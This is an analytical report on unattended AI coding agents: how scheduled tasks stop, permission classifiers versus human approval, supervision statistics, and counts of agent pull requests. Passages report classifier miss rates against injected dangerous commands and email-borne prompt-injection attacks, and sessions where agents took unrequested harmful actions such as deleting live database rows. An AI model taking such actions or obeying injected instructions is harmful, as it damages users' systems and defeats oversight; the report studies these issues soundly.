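Claude Code doesn't accept "you have my approval" in a saved prompt as consent. If a developer types "don't deploy until I've reviewed this" and leaves, the classifier rereads that message at each check. In a long session, though, Claude Code may drop the message when it condenses the conversation, and the restriction is then lost. A deny rule in the settings avoids this problem.

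Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment that compared the classifier with human approval. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers coding work and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. The classifier blocked 937 (89 percent) of the same commands. Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

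The classifier missed 116 commands, and the testers caught 6 of those. Having the testers review what the classifier let through would have raised the total caught from 937 to 943. This suggests that an unattended run in auto mode loses very little protection from the user's absence, if that user would have approved and rejected commands as these testers did.

That condition may not hold. The testers worked in a test environment and had no code of their own to lose. The shop owner who returns on Monday has one draft to read and can look up the customer's order. Anthropic also reports that Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents but only 3 percent of individual permission requests, which suggests that people take some decisions more seriously than others. The experiment is good evidence against asking people to approve every command, but much weaker evidence against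 ChatGPT's practice of stopping before a message goes out.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3 percent of manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of auto mode sessions. A model did the grading, and users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, so some of the gap may come from differences in the work.

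An agent that reads email at night can also encounter hostile instructions hidden in the messages. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired, tried 72 such attacks ten times each, and none succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But the classifier missed 7 percent of a different set of attacks, from the safety company Apollo Research, even after Anthropic had strengthened it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, so developers who follow that advice can't leave such changes to an unattended routine.

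### How a task stops

Most of the ways a task can stop have little to do with whether the work is finished.

| Cause | Example | How the work can start again |
|---|---|---|
| An end condition comes true | ChatGPT learns that a parcel has arrived | The user sets a new task |
| The task expires | A recurring Claude Code loop reaches seven days | The user creates it again |
| Inactivity | OpenAI pauses an inactive ChatGPT task | The user resumes it |
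| Someone deletes or archives the chat | ChatGPT pauses the task created there | The user resumes it |
| The account reaches a usage cap | A routine has no subscription allowance left | Runs can start again when the allowance resets |
| Access ends | A routine loses its GitHub connection | The user reconnects; after 72 hours, the user must also turn the routine back on |
| An administrator turns the feature off | An owner disables routines for an organisation | The owner enables them again |

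Of the things that can stop a task, only the end condition depends on the task's result. The others can stop a useful task or leave a pointless one running. A usage cap is a particularly poor way to stop a forgotten routine, because the runs start again when the allowance resets.

OpenAI doesn't define an inactive task or say how long a task must be inactive before OpenAI may pause it. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI expands ChatGPT scheduled tasks with new hub*, writes that "unattended" tasks may pause after a period of inactivity, which suggests that OpenAI judges inactivity by whether the user responds. If OpenAI instead judges it by whether the task has anything to report, a security monitor could pause because it had found no problems, when the user would least expect to need to check on it.

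When Claude chooses the interval for a loop in Claude Code, it has to schedule each repetition itself. If it neither schedules the next one nor ends the loop, Claude Code tries once more about 20 minutes later. The loop ends if Claude doesn't schedule another repetition then. Loops on a fixed interval don't have this check.

Administrators often have only broad controls. A Copilot automation is private to the person who created it, and even a repository's administrators can't see it in a list. They can see the sessions it starts, including the prompt, and can turn off automations for the whole repository. This would stop a colleague's runaway task but also everyone else's useful ones, as would the switch for routines in a Claude organisation.

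### Five tasks and a user who never returns

Suppose a developer sets up five tasks and never opens any of these products again. Suppose also that payments continue, the connected accounts stay valid, and the laptop stays awake with Claude Code open. No run needs approval or uses up an allowance, and the monitor's end condition is never met.

| Task | After a day | After a week | After 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
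| Hourly ChatGPT monitor | 24 checks | Up to 168 checks; OpenAI may have paused it | Up to 720 checks; OpenAI may have paused it |
| Nightly Claude Code routine | 1 run | 7 runs; unread pull requests accumulating | 30 runs; still active |
| Hourly Claude Code loop | About 24 repetitions | About 168 repetitions; runs one last time and deletes itself | Gone for about three weeks |
| Claude Code routine set to run once, in two weeks | Waiting | Waiting | Ran on day 14, then turned itself off |
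| Copilot cloud coding task | Finished or timed out; any pull request is waiting for review | No further work | No further work; the pull request may conflict with newer code |

The five tasks could produce about 920 runs in 30 days, more than three-quarters of them from the monitor. Only the nightly routine is certain to still be active at the end of the month. Anthropic doesn't describe pausing routines when the user is inactive, so the routine would continue until someone turned it off or a payment or access problem stopped it.

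A scheduled task might stop being useful while its user is away. If the prompt tells Claude to fix the top bug and nobody merges the fixes, the same bug may stay at the top of the list, and Claude could open 30 pull requests for it.

Cloud coding tasks are the safest to leave unattended because GitHub ends stuck sessions and a finished pull request has no effect until someone acts on it.

Small changes to the assumptions greatly affect how long these tasks run. If the developer closes the laptop on the first evening, the loop stops that day. If the monitor needs approval to send an email, it may stop at the first one and make no further checks. In that case, the unanswered request is useful because it stops a task whose user has gone.

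### Lapsed plans, former employees and dead account holders

Payment is likely to stop at some point. When a paused Claude subscription resumes, the user has to turn their routines back on. Anthropic doesn't describe what happens after a cancellation, but routines require a paid plan, so they presumably stop.

OpenAI's help page on scheduled tasks doesn't cover what happens to them when a paid plan lapses. The question is harder there because free accounts can also schedule tasks. A Pro subscriber with 15 hourly tasks who moved to a free account would be 12 over the limit, and each task would run far more often than free accounts allow. OpenAI doesn't explain which tasks would keep running or whether the subscriber would have to choose.

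Cancelling a plan can also lock users out of automations they created. In *Automation not accessible by its creator*, a Cursor user asked for help deleting an automation whose page had started returning a "not found" error. The user had noticed only after following a link from Slack. Cursor confirmed the bug. The automation belonged to a team, but the user had apparently cancelled the team plan and so was no longer registered as its creator. Cursor promised to report back after deleting the old automations, but the thread closed 22 days later with no further message.

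When an employee leaves, what happens to their scheduled task depends on whose account runs it. Anthropic's page on routines has no procedure for transferring one to a colleague. When an organisation that gave someone Copilot access removes them, GitHub ends that access. Their automations would presumably stop, since GitHub bills the creator for each one, but its page on automations doesn't cover this case. A colleague could still copy the prompt from an earlier session.

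With Cursor, an automation can run as its creator or under a team's service account. Cursor's *Service Accounts* says that automations under a service account continue "even as people and roles change", which suits a nightly security check that the whole team needs. It also means that a forgotten task won't end because its creator leaves or changes roles, so someone else has to decide when the work is no longer worth doing. That person may have to be an administrator. Cursor confirmed that only team administrators could manage team-owned automations when T.H asked for wider editing rights in *Team-owned Automations should support collaborative editing by team members*.

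Changing accounts can stop tasks that people still want. In *Automations not triggering for organization repositories (works for personal repos)*, a Cursor user reports that after they switched to a personal account, automations stopped responding to events in an organisation's repositories but still worked for personal ones.

Neither OpenAI's page on scheduled tasks nor Anthropic's on routines mentions the death of an account holder. The tasks would presumably continue until a payment failed, a connection expired or someone with the password stopped them. A private news briefing would do little harm. But a routine that posts to Slack could keep writing to colleagues in the dead person's name, and they might have no way to turn it off. OpenAI's approval rule offers some protection, because a ChatGPT task that needs approval before posting would wait for it instead of posting.

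### Runs that fail without an error

A task can also keep running without achieving anything. In July, a routine's run got a green status if its session exited without an infrastructure error, even if Claude couldn't do the work. The current history page marks only failed and cancelled runs, so a run that achieved nothing still looks successful.

Suppose the developer with the nightly bug fix disconnects Linear. The routine still starts at 2 a.m., copies the code and opens a session. Claude cannot read the bug list, so it explains this in its final message and stops. The history shows no error because the session ended normally. The same could happen if the network settings blocked a site that Claude needed.

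After a month, the history would look much the same as it would after 30 successful repairs. The developer might not notice the missing pull requests for a while, knowing that some nights bring no fix. Users can ask Claude why a particular run did nothing, and Claude can then check the log for tool errors and refused permissions, but they would have to suspect a problem first.

A better precaution is to have Claude post a short message after every run, even if it finds nothing to fix. A morning without a message is then a warning, though the developer still has to notice that it's missing. When there is a fix, the message should name the bug and link to the pull request, because "task complete" would be little more useful than the green status.

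### Outages in Copilot's cloud agent

GitHub's incident reports describe failures in the service itself, which no prompt could have prevented. On January 30, 2026, according to GitHub's *Degraded Experience* (2026), some Copilot sessions appeared to be in progress after their jobs had finished, and others remained in the queue. A configuration switch had sent internal messages to a new destination, and the resulting errors blocked other important messages. GitHub turned off the switch and redeployed the affected software, ending the problem after 58 minutes.

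Four weeks later, an internal credential expired, and about 87 percent of attempts to start or use agent sessions ran into errors. GitHub's *Incident with Copilot agent sessions* (2026) records the incident as lasting from 22:53 to 23:46 UTC. Engineers replaced the credential, and service began to recover within minutes.

The longest of these outages, on April 9, lasted about four and a half hours. GitHub (2026) reported that an internal service had exceeded its request limits, and a caching bug kept it marked as over the limit after the restriction should have ended. On average, about 84 percent of requests to start a session failed, and queue waits reached 54 minutes, up from the usual 15 to 40 seconds. GitHub (2026) also reported that a network change on May 6 prevented users from starting or viewing sessions for 11 minutes, until engineers reversed it.

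GitHub must have found the May fault within 11 minutes and the January and February faults in less than an hour, because it had to find each one before repairing it. An absent user could take much longer to find out. On February 27, a developer at the keyboard would have seen an error and could have tried again after midnight UTC, but someone who had assigned Copilot a bug and gone home might not have learned until the next morning that it had never started.

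## How long agents work without a person: evidence from Claude Code and Codex

Anthropic and OpenAI have published large studies of how long their coding agents work and how people supervise them. The studies rely on product records, which rarely show whether the user was present, so some of their measures indicate a user's absence better than others.

### Turn duration in Claude Code

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) timed individual turns in Claude Code. A turn starts when Claude begins work and ends when Claude finishes, Claude asks a question or the user interrupts. Its duration is therefore the longest the user could have been away while Claude worked on that message. The user may have been away for much less time, or not at all. Claude Code's default settings at the time required users to approve each action by hand, so a user might have approved several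 actions during one turn.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. That is barely enough time for a user to leave the room, so the typical turn is poor evidence about unattended work.

The longest turns are more informative. The 99.9th percentile, the duration that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then slipped to roughly 42 minutes. Almost all percentiles below the 99th barely changed. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise*, Anthropic's June 2026 follow-up, reports about four turns in a typical session. If long turns were spread evenly across sessions, about one session in 250 would contain a turn above the 99.9th percentile.

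Anthropic suggests two reasons for the dip. The number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February, which could have changed the mix of sessions, and people returning from the holidays may have switched from hobby projects to narrower work tasks. The earlier rise shows only the net effect of several possible changes, since bigger jobs would lengthen turns while faster models and subagents working in parallel would shorten them.

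The increase was gradual and didn't jump when Anthropic released new models. Anthropic infers that growing trust and more ambitious projects contributed, and that existing models could handle more autonomy than users were giving them. The inference about trust and projects is reasonable. The published curve is a seven-day average, which would spread a sudden jump over a week, not three months.

The evidence for unused autonomy is weaker. Anthropic compares its 42 minutes with an estimate from METR, a research group that measures how difficult a task AI models can complete, that Claude Opus 4.5 would succeed half the time on tasks that take a person nearly five hours. But METR's hours are human working time, and a model that did five hours of human work in 40 minutes would have no unused autonomy. Anthropic acknowledges that the two numbers aren't directly comparable, but still uses them to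 argue that people give models less latitude than the models can handle.

Other datasets also show many short turns and a few long ones. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding-agent sessions from open-source developers, reports a 99.9th percentile of 55 minutes for Claude Code. *AI Agent Autonomy*, an analysis by jellyfishresearch of Claude Code records from companies that use Jellyfish's software, reports 94 minutes. Jellyfish's formula adds a minute to every turn, so its median of one minute is the lowest possible and is consistent with Anthropic's 45 seconds.

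Jellyfish's turn durations include idle time. In a small sample of its longest runs, one agent ran for more than three hours because it was waiting for automated checks to finish. Another repeated a check every ten minutes and produced no output. Long turns therefore partly reflect how slow a company's tests are.

Jellyfish also estimated how much of each turn the human was active for. In 83 percent of the longest turns, the human was active for 30 percent of the time or less, compared with 9 percent of turns below the 90th percentile. Part of this difference comes from defining a turn as ending when the human next does something, since a turn can hardly become very long while the human is busy in the session.

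### Auto-approval, interruptions and whether experienced users still watch

Anthropic found that people who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval, in which Claude works without any manual approval, in roughly 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent.

Auto-approval makes a long absence much more practical because Claude doesn't have to wait for permission. But it is weak evidence that the user has left, since a user can approve everything in advance and still watch the screen.

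Auto mode is now the default, so repeating this measurement could produce a much higher rate even if users trusted Claude no more than before.

The interruption rate is the share of turns in which the user stops Claude while it is working. New users, with around 10 sessions, interrupted 5 percent of turns, while more experienced users interrupted about 9 percent. Of all these measures, an interruption is the clearest evidence that a user was present, but only at that moment. During a turn without an interruption, the user may or may not have been watching.

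Anthropic takes the two trends together to mean that experienced users still supervise Claude but do it differently. In its account, beginners check each action before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong.

Some of the evidence supports this. The most common reason users interrupted, at 32 percent, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, which suggests that they were following the work. Giving up manual approval may also reduce safety less than it seems to, since the paid testers in Anthropic's later experiment let most of the dangerous commands through.

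However, interruptions could rise even if experienced users watched less. A user who approves every action can stop Claude by refusing one, but with auto-approval on, interrupting is the main way to stop it, so some of the increase may replace refusals. Another 17 percent of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, which a user could easily notice on returning after twenty minutes away.

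The increases in auto-approval and interruptions may also come from different users. If half of experienced users watched closely and interrupted often, while the other half turned on auto-approval and left, both averages would rise even though half the users had stopped monitoring. The interruption rate within long, auto-approved turns would be a better test of whether users still monitor the agent after turning on auto-approval.

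The most experienced users are also unusual. Anthropic's data on auto-approval and interruptions cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and it published the study on February 18, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing than most to trust Claude from the start.

Anthropic's interpretation is probably right for ordinary turns, which end before most people would walk away. It is weakest for turns of 40 minutes or more, when the user has good reason to do something else.

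What users do after a turn ends is easier to establish. In *SWE-chat*, users pushed back after about 46 percent of prompts, and at a similar rate when they left all the coding to the agent, so they were evidently looking at the results. But a correction typed after Claude has stopped shows only that the user came back, perhaps hours later.

Claude can also stop to ask the user a question, which would leave the job waiting if nobody was there to answer. Anthropic found that Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On the most complex tasks, it also asked more often than users interrupted it. Claude stopped to offer a choice between approaches in about 35 percent of cases, and to request missing passwords or access in 12 percent.

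*SWE-chat* found that Claude Code asked for clarification in about 3 percent of turns, lower than the interruption rates in Anthropic's data. Anthropic may count more kinds of pause, since the reasons for stopping in its data include gathering test results and diagnostic information.

The June follow-up measured how much work each prompt produced, not how long the work took. It covered about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people. A prompt led to about 10 actions on average and sometimes more than 100. People made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do, but only 20 percent of those about how to do it.

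Anthropic also had a model rate how well each user understood the task. Prompts from experts led to about 12 actions each, compared with five for novices. People who delegate more work per prompt therefore tend to be better able to judge the result. This makes their delegation look less careless, but it doesn't show that they watched the agent work.

### Human involvement in a million tool calls

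Anthropic also studied its public API, which other companies' software uses to access Claude. Anthropic couldn't reliably link API requests into sessions, so it examined individual tool calls. It used Claude to judge from the surrounding context whether a human was involved in each of 998,481 randomly chosen calls.

About 73 percent of the calls appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds because Claude, which made the judgments, sometimes found human involvement where there was none. An agent that moderates comments, for example, reads messages from people who aren't directing it. When Anthropic's researchers checked the judgments by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it had said that no human was involved.

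Therefore, at least about 27 percent of the calls, or 270,000, probably had no human in the loop. Humans were involved in 87 percent of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing one line of code, but in 67 percent of calls on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic points out that approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

These percentages are at best a rough guide to whether a person was absent. A person may count as "in the loop" because they wrote the request, even if they left soon afterwards. The percentages may also miss people who are involved, because a customer's staff may review an agent's work in a system that Anthropic can't see. Some calls also came from tests and simulations. Anthropic couldn't tell, for instance, whether the financial trades Claude ordered actually took place.

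The 27 percent is a share of tool calls, so it doesn't show what share of agents or runs nobody oversees. An overnight coding job that makes 500 tool calls is 500 times as likely to appear in the sample as a job that makes one. Software engineering, which often involves long series of edits and tests, accounted for nearly half the calls. The sample also includes work with little sign of a conversation, such as system checks during an agent's "heartbeat", a regular signal to check for anything that needs doing.

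Anthropic found that 80 percent of tool calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. Only 0.8 percent of calls appeared irreversible. Both figures are relevant to how much harm an agent might do while the user is away. Permission limits work whether or not anyone is there.

### Daily runtime in Codex

The most detailed evidence on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, comes from *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026). Four of the paper's six authors work for OpenAI, and the other two contributed as paid contractors. The paper compares OpenAI's employees with people on personal plans and people on business plans.

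Daily runtime is the total time a user's Codex turns are active, counted on the day each turn begins. The times of parallel turns are added together, so the total can exceed 24 hours. The count includes gaps of up to 30 minutes between Codex's responses and excludes longer ones, which usually mean Codex is paused or waiting for the user.

On June 11, 2026, the median OpenAI employee who used Codex had 2.5 hours of runtime. That total could come from one agent working alone for much of the morning, or from three agents working for 50 minutes each during the same hour while the employee was at the desk.

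At the 99th percentile, employees had recently averaged about 71 hours of agent work a day, equal to about three agents running continuously. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026), a companion to the paper, similarly reports that its heaviest users regularly exceeded 60 hours.

Even a daily total of 71 agent-hours suggests but doesn't prove that the user was away for some of the work. Three agents running all day and night would produce about that total, and the user would have to sleep for part of it. However, nine agents working through an eight-hour day would produce about the same total, and the user could be present throughout. The total can also include hours worked after the day ends, because a turn's full length is counted on the day it begins. If an employee starts a 25-hour run at 11 p.m., all 25 hours count towards a day that has one hour left.

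Codex runtime at the 99th percentile had risen by nearly 88 percent within OpenAI since April 7. During the period that Johnston and colleagues studied, it rose by about 50 percent among people on personal plans and 25 percent among those on business plans. The typical user outside OpenAI still used Codex only intermittently.

OpenAI is also an unusually easy place to use agents heavily. Its employees know the models well and have no usage limits, and the company had encouraged every department to adopt Codex through training and regular feedback. Employees elsewhere with usage limits have less reason to leave several agents running, so these figures are a poor guide to other workplaces.

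### Two different counts of parallel work

Johnston and colleagues measured concurrency as the largest number of Codex turns a user had running at once during the week before June 11. The turns had to be in different threads and overlap for at least 30 seconds. By this count, 63.9 percent of people on personal plans and 67.4 percent of those on business plans never ran two turns at once, and most of the rest peaked at two.

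Within OpenAI, only 10.7 percent of users never ran more than one turn at a time, and 28.6 percent ran five or more at once at some point. These figures measure divided attention better than they measure absence. Someone at a desk with five agents running is probably not reading all five logs, but may still notice a question from any of them, in which case all five runs are attended.

Nine days earlier, OpenAI's *The Next Era of Knowledge Work* (2026) had reported that roughly 50 percent of users had more than one Codex task running at some point during the day, up from less than a third in mid-April. The later paper found parallel turns among only about a third of outside users over a whole week. If both had covered the same people and used the same definition, the weekly figure should have been at least as high as the daily one.

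OpenAI's June 2 document counts "tasks" but doesn't define a task or set a minimum overlap, so two jobs that overlap for ten seconds could count as parallel there but not in the paper. The same is true of two jobs within one thread, such as work that an agent has split between subagents.

The two sources may also count different groups of users. Suppose 100 people use Codex in a week. Thirty-five use it every day and always run tasks in parallel, while the other 65 each use it on one day and run one task at a time. Over the week, 35 percent of users run parallel tasks. But on an average day, about 44 people use Codex, and 35 of them, about 80 percent, run parallel tasks. If OpenAI's "users" were the people active on a given day, this effect alone could explain the gap.

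Use by OpenAI's own staff can't account for it, because Codex had more than 5 million weekly users by then. The rise since mid-April may still be real if OpenAI counted tasks the same way throughout. The paper's figure is more useful for the level of parallel work because its definition is clear.

### Hours of human work are not hours of running time

Johnston and colleagues also had a model read a sample of Codex requests and estimate how long each task would take an experienced person without AI. The share of sampled users who made at least one request estimated to take an hour or more rose from 35.4 percent in December 2025 to 70.2 percent by May 2026. For tasks estimated at eight hours or more, the share rose from 2.1 to 25.6 percent.

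These numbers estimate how long the tasks would take a person, so they don't show that a quarter of users leave Codex running for a full working day. Codex might finish an eight-hour human task in 20 minutes. An agent can also take longer than the human estimate, for example if it waits three hours for tests that need only a few minutes of a person's attention.

The percentages count users who made at least one such request in the month, so they don't measure how common long tasks were. A user who sent 200 small requests and one large one counts the same as a user who sent only large ones. The sample was 0.1 percent of people on personal plans who had let OpenAI train on their data, and OpenAI calls the estimates "directional rather than exact".

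The first turn in a Codex thread was more than twice as likely as the fourth to involve over an hour of human work. Users tend to hand over the largest piece of work first and then ask for refinements, so the best time to walk away is probably just after starting a thread.

### Later figures from OpenAI's researchers

OpenAI has published newer measurements since June, but they cover only its research organisation, not its customers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported in September that, by mid-August, agents were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every workday of human labour. OpenAI counts eight hours as a workday, so agents ran for nearly 25 hours for each day a researcher worked. Before June, agents' total runtime was lower than total human working time.

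By October the figure had reached 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per calendar day, 11 times as high as in May, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). The August figure of 3.1 was per human workday. If researchers work five days a week, the October figure is equivalent to about eight per human workday, or about two and a half times the August figure. That is a larger increase than a direct comparison of 3.1 and 5.7 suggests.

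Infobae also reports that two-thirds of researchers ran four or more agents at once at peak times. A Russian report on the same update, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), adds that more than a tenth ran at least 16. OpenAI's September concurrency figures included subagents. If the October figures do too, a researcher with four agents may have launched only one, which then created three subagents. The June paper counted turns in separate threads, so its figures aren't comparable.

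The September post also reports that, over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of these agents' successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. Some of those interventions may have been optional, but many of the tasks would probably have stalled or gone wrong if the researcher had left for the day.

Agents have since become better at finishing tasks alone. The November update of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October they completed without help 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. According to Infobae, OpenAI warned that researchers may also have changed which tasks they delegated.

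Agents succeeded on their own in 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring the training of a model, but in only 25 percent of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. Monitoring suits unattended work because much of it consists of waiting for something to go wrong. But a researcher may still have been watching when an agent finished a task alone, so the success rates measure how often people could have left rather than how often they did.

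### Runs missing from both studies

Anthropic's figures for turn duration, auto-approval and interruptions cover only interactive Claude Code sessions, in which a person and Claude exchange messages. Its June follow-up has the same restriction. Johnston and colleagues exclude non-interactive turns, such as those run as part of a batch script, from daily runtime. If a developer uses a script to start Codex every night, hours of work could be missing from the runtime figures.

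The exclusion removes many of the runs in which a person is least likely to be present. Anthropic's sample of API tool calls isn't limited to interactive use, but it can't show how long any run lasted. Jellyfish's records may include some non-interactive runs, but Jellyfish hasn't separated them from the rest, so some of its longest turns may come from people at a keyboard and others from scripts.

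Newer features are harder to classify as interactive or not. Anthropic published its February study two months before it released routines. Each company's labels determine whether a routine's run counts as interactive once the developer replies to it, and whether a Codex thread automation counts as interactive at all.

It is also unclear how the missing runs would change the averages. Nightly jobs that last an hour would increase the number of very long turns. But a script that uses Claude to write a one-line summary of each of 5,000 files would add thousands of very short runs, which could lower the median even as the total amount of unattended work increased.

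Anthropic said in June that the non-interactive use it had excluded was "a substantial share of activity". It gave no percentage but said developing a way to measure it was a priority for future work.

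## How many code changes come from cloud agents

A cloud coding agent usually submits its work as a pull request, which anyone can see if the repository is public. Many agents also sign their pull requests or open them from their own accounts. Outsiders can therefore count these pull requests without access to company records, which they can't do for a chat assistant's morning briefings.

### How to recognise an agent's pull request

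Popescu, Gros and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild*, searched GitHub for signs of pull requests from five coding agents. Jules, from Google, and Devin, from Cognition, open pull requests from their own accounts. Codex and Copilot work on branches whose names begin with "codex/" and "copilot/". Claude Code normally adds a line crediting Claude to the pull request description.

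Some of these marks are better evidence of cloud work than others. Jules and Devin work on remote machines, but Claude Code adds the same mark whether it runs in the cloud or in a terminal on a developer's laptop. *Rise of the Overnight Agents* (Gupta, 2026) attributes the Codex mark to the Codex app, which can also work locally or in the cloud.

The marks also miss a lot of work. Outsiders can't search private repositories, and developers can turn off Claude's credit. Work from Codex's command-line tool usually appears under the developer's own name. *The Invisible Agent Problem* (Vaughan, 2026) describes how Arsham Khosravani and Audris Mockus took a census of more than 180 million repositories and found that traditional methods of detecting bots undercount agents' contributions by a factor of 30.

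Gupta, a co-founder of the code-review company Greptile, found a similar gap among its customers. Fewer than 1 percent of their pull requests listed a bot as the author, but 27.6 percent of those merged in April 2026 carried some mark of an agent. Gupta describes the marked pull requests as generated by AI from end to end, but the marks don't prove this. A pull request from a developer who spent an afternoon correcting Claude in a terminal may carry the same mark as one from an overnight run.

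In Gupta's counts for the month to April 14, about 82 percent of the agent-marked pull requests were Claude's. Devin and Cursor's background agents, which work in the cloud, produced about 18,500, or 2 percent of all the merged pull requests Gupta counted. Including every Codex pull request raises the share to about 5 percent. Claude's cloud sessions would add more, but the credit on a pull request doesn't show whether Claude ran in the cloud or locally.

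### Cursor's own pull requests

In February 2026, Truell, Cursor's chief executive, wrote that cloud agents created 35 percent of the pull requests Cursor merged internally. Anthropic (2026) gives a similar figure, "30%+", in its summary of a talk by the Cursor engineer in charge of these agents.

Daily News' *Cursor AI Reports 56% of Merged Pull Requests Now Generated by Cloud* gives a higher figure of 56 percent, up from 10 percent in December. It attributes the figure to Cursor, but neither Truell's post nor Cursor's page of usage data includes it. The figure is plausible because the share had already reached 35 percent by late February, but it is second-hand.

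Either share is a poor guide to other companies, because Cursor's employees build the product and so have more reason to use it. The figures also don't separate runs that people started from automated ones, and they presumably include pull requests from the automations Cursor runs on its own code. If the share did rise to 56 percent, some of the increase could have come from new automations rather than from employees delegating more work.

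Jellyfish's software covers many companies' private work. Jellyfish's *The AI Divide Is Growing* reports that, at the end of February 2026, agents accounted for about 2 percent of pull requests at the median company and 14.5 percent at the 90th percentile. By August, Jellyfish put the share at 48 percent among "top adopters". Jellyfish counts any pull request that an agent opened or committed to, so a developer's own pull request can count because of one small change by an agent, which may have been running on the developer's laptop rather than in the cloud.

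### How often a conversation leads to a pull request

Cursor (2026) also published data on its customers' conversations with cloud agents in June 2026. About a third of one-turn conversations opened a pull request, compared with more than four in five of those with 12 or more turns. The share of these pull requests that merged fell from 67 percent for the shortest conversations to 59 percent for the longest. Multiplying the two rates gives about 22 merged pull requests per 100 one-turn conversations and at least 47 per 100 of the longest ones.

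Cursor labels the data "Human cloud agents". The data presumably excludes runs that automations started, but Cursor doesn't define the label or give corresponding rates for automated runs.

The conversations most likely to produce a pull request are also the ones with the most human involvement, since a person who sends 12 messages has returned 11 times. One-turn conversations are closer to a developer handing over a task and leaving. Two-thirds of them produced no pull request, although some of those users may only have wanted a question answered. Longer conversations may do better partly because people give up early on tasks that are going badly.

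### Academic datasets from 2025

The best-known public dataset is AIDev. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) describes its first version, which contained 456,535 pull requests by five agents, about 90 percent of them from Codex. Li, Zhang and Hassan expanded the dataset in *AIDev* (2026) to 932,791 pull requests from 116,211 repositories, with a cutoff of August 1, 2025.

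Only 33,596 of these pull requests came from repositories with more than 100 stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like or want to follow. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) divides them into 21,799 from Codex, 4,970 from Copilot, 4,827 from Devin, 1,541 from Cursor and 459 from Claude Code. Claude Code had few because the dataset ends before its rapid growth.

Popescu and colleagues compared about 91,000 agent pull requests with about 21,000 apparently human ones from June to August 2025. Roughly three-quarters of the pull requests from Codex and Jules were in repositories with no stars, versus 40.5 percent of the human ones. Many of these repositories are probably personal projects with nobody else to review a change. A raw count of agent pull requests is therefore a poor measure of how much agents contribute to widely used software.

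These datasets also predate the general-purpose triggers that arrived in early 2026, so people probably started nearly all the runs that produced the 2025 pull requests.

### GitHub's totals and the Amplifying index

GitHub can count pull requests in private repositories too, but it has published few figures on agents. Agents created 17 million pull requests on the site in March 2026, according to the podcast AI & I, which interviewed GitHub's chief operating officer, Kyle Daigle. GitHub's technology chief said users were merging 90 million pull requests a month that spring, according to Basil's Workshop's *Ninety Million Pull Requests*. A year earlier the average was about 43 million a month, based on the annual total in GitHub's *Octoverse* (2025).

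Agents opened 17 million pull requests, equal to about 19 percent of the 90 million that people and agents merged. More pull requests are opened than merged, so the agents' share of new pull requests in GitHub's count was probably below 19 percent.

A more recent report, the November edition of *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) by the research firm Amplifying, attributes 214.1 million "units" of public work to agents, 83 percent of them to Claude Code. A unit can be a commit or a pull request, depending on the agent. Amplifying counts Codex in pull requests because Codex doesn't sign its commits. The total exaggerates Claude Code's lead, since Claude Code has more than 40 signed commits for each pull request in the index.

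Comparing weekly pull requests is fairer. The table combines Amplifying's count for one week in late October with merge rates from two sources. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) analysed 7,156 pull requests from AIDev's more popular repositories. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026) covers public repositories in general and leaves out recent pull requests that haven't had time to merge. The review rates come from Amplifying's *Autonomy* (2026) and cover merged pull requests from May and June 2026. "Significant" repositories belong to an organisation or have at least 10 stars.

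| Agent | Pull requests in a week, October 2026 | Merge rate, popular repositories, to mid-2025 | Merge rate, June 2026 | Human-reviewed, significant repositories | Human-reviewed, all repositories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 1.6 million | 71.9% | 91.5% | 33.3% | 24.2% |
| Codex | 318,000 | 77.9% | 87.1% | 38.7% | 24.2% |
| Cursor | 119,000 | 74.5% | 66.4% | 87.5% | 60% |
| Jules | 23,134 | Not included | 43.3% | 37.5% | 26.7% |
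| Copilot | 12,025 | 68.0% | 80.5% | 78.3% | 68.3% |
| Devin | 10,623 | 61.6% | 61.3% | 41.7% | 18.3% |

The Claude Code row mixes local and cloud work, so it can't be used to count cloud work alone. The other five rows add up to about 483,000 pull requests a week.

In the December edition, Amplifying reports only 170 weekly pull requests for Copilot and 9 for Jules. These two unrelated products fell almost to zero within the same four weeks, so a change in how GitHub labels or indexes the work seems much more likely than a real decline. Amplifying treats Copilot's decline as real because it counts that agent's pull requests exactly, but it also says that Codex briefly seemed to vanish in November 2025 when an earlier signal stopped working.

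Amplifying's all-time totals also need careful reading. They give Cursor 614,000 pull requests as of June, but Amplifying's *Cursor* (2026) counts 858,450 in eight weeks from August to October.

### Why merge rates differ

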